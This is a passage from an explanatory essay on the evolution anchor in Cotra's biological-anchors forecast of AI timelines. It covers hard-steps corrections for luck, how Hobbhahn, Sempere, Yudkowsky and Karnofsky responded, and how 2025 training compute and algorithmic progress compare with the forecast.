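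The Earth probably has a little over a billion habitable years left, which suggests that there were only a few hard steps. If there had been seven, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split.

Erdil turned this model into a correction for the anchor. Hanson's middle scenario has one civilisation that spreads through space for every 10^20 planets. The correction is much smaller than a factor of 10^20, because running a single search for longer helps far more than running many side by side and keeping the best one. The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Raising a chance of one in 10^20 to near certainty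 would then take roughly 10^(20/6), or 2,000, times as long, which is 3.3 orders of magnitude. Three steps would require 6.7 orders and twelve would require 1.7. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably no more than six orders, which would put the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

Erdil also described a case that needs no correction for luck. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last ten million years, that period probably didn't include a hard step, because the steps in Hanson's model are hundreds of millions of years apart. The same assumption favors the low counts in the first table. A forecaster who thinks only the last few million years mattered can count human ancestors and ignore luck, but one who thinks the difficult part came earlier has to include the fish or the worms and may also have to add several orders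 of magnitude for luck, which could cancel a discount of four orders of magnitude.

The intelligence of crows and octopuses limits how much luck evolution could have needed to get from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, but only if their kind of intelligence could evolve into the human kind. Shulman and Bostrom compare these animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess without being a step towards anything more general. The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence for luck than it seems, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving. Humans have taken over the niche, and every other hominin is extinct.

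### What forecasters did with the anchor

Forecasters who thought the evolution anchor too high have mostly given it less weight instead of lowering its estimate. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, reduced its weight from Cotra's 10% to 3%, or 5% in the version closest to his overall view. He argued that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that developers can build in human knowledge and so skip large parts of evolution. His median date for having enough compute for transformative AI was 2036, against Cotra's 2052, and he has since moved it to 2030 or earlier. He gave most of the weight he took from the evolution and genome anchors to anchors with lower estimates, but he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and smaller models, so the difference between his date and Cotra's doesn't show the effect of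 reducing the evolution anchor's weight alone.

Lowering the evolution anchor's weight to 3% leaves its estimate at 10^41 FLOP but treats that estimate as probably irrelevant. Subtracting four orders of magnitude lowers the estimate itself to 10^37, below Cotra's highest neural-network estimate of 10^38. Cotra thought the evolution anchor should be the most conservative of the six hypotheses, and after the subtraction it no longer would be. A forecaster who accepts the discount would need another way to represent the possibility that present methods work badly.

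Sempere's objection implied longer timelines instead, but he recommended only small changes, of about 0.1% for someone who puts little weight on the anchor and about 10% for someone who relied on Cotra's estimate and now replaces the anchor with something much later. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his view, progress depends on new kinds of algorithm that nobody can foresee, so knowing how much computation present methods or evolution would need does little to help predict when AI will arrive.

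Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with many of the criticisms but still found the anchors useful. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by brute trial and error, but used the anchors to judge which dates would be surprising. Cotra's projections implied that by 2100 developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history had performed. Partly for this reason, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. For this purpose, overestimating the compute is a smaller problem than underestimating it. If four orders of magnitude of evolution's computation were unnecessary, developers would reach the milestone sooner and his bound would still hold. If simulating a realistic environment, or correcting for Earth having been unusually lucky, added six orders of magnitude, the bound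 could fail.

### Present training runs and the forecast's record

In September 2025, the highest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and later runs have probably used more. According to Astral Codex Ten, the compute available for training has been growing 3.6-fold a year. The table shows how long that growth would have to continue from 2025 to reach each estimate.

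| Estimate | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above the 2025 run | Years at 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchor | 10^41 | 14.3 | 26 |
| Middle case after the discount | 5 × 10^36 | 10 | 18 |
| Human ancestors only | 2 × 10^34 | 7.6 | 14 |

At this rate of compute growth, each order of magnitude subtracted from the anchor brings the date forward by a little under two years. That is a lower limit, because spending on chips and power can't keep growing this fast for decades, and each order of magnitude will take longer once growth slows. Subtracting four orders of magnitude would bring the date forward by about eight years, or by several decades if compute grew only 30% a year.

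Algorithms have also become more efficient, by a factor of about three a year, so effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's forecast assumed only 3.6-fold growth a year, as did Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which found a 44-fold improvement in image classifiers over seven years, and then adjusted it downwards. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like image classification. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's model with data from the research group Epoch AI. With Epoch's growth rates, the model predicts artificial general intelligence in about 2030 instead of 2043.

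The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to this error. Cotra forecast too late a date because effective compute grew faster than she expected. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred so far.

If the 2030 date is right, the largest training run by then would use around 10^29 FLOP at the present rate of growth. That is 12 orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor, and weak selection for cognition could explain only part of the gap. Gradient descent and training data would explain much of the rest. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the products of human intelligence, which evolution did not have. A model trained on human writing with 10^29 FLOP could be transformative even if evolving its intelligence from scratch would take 10^41.
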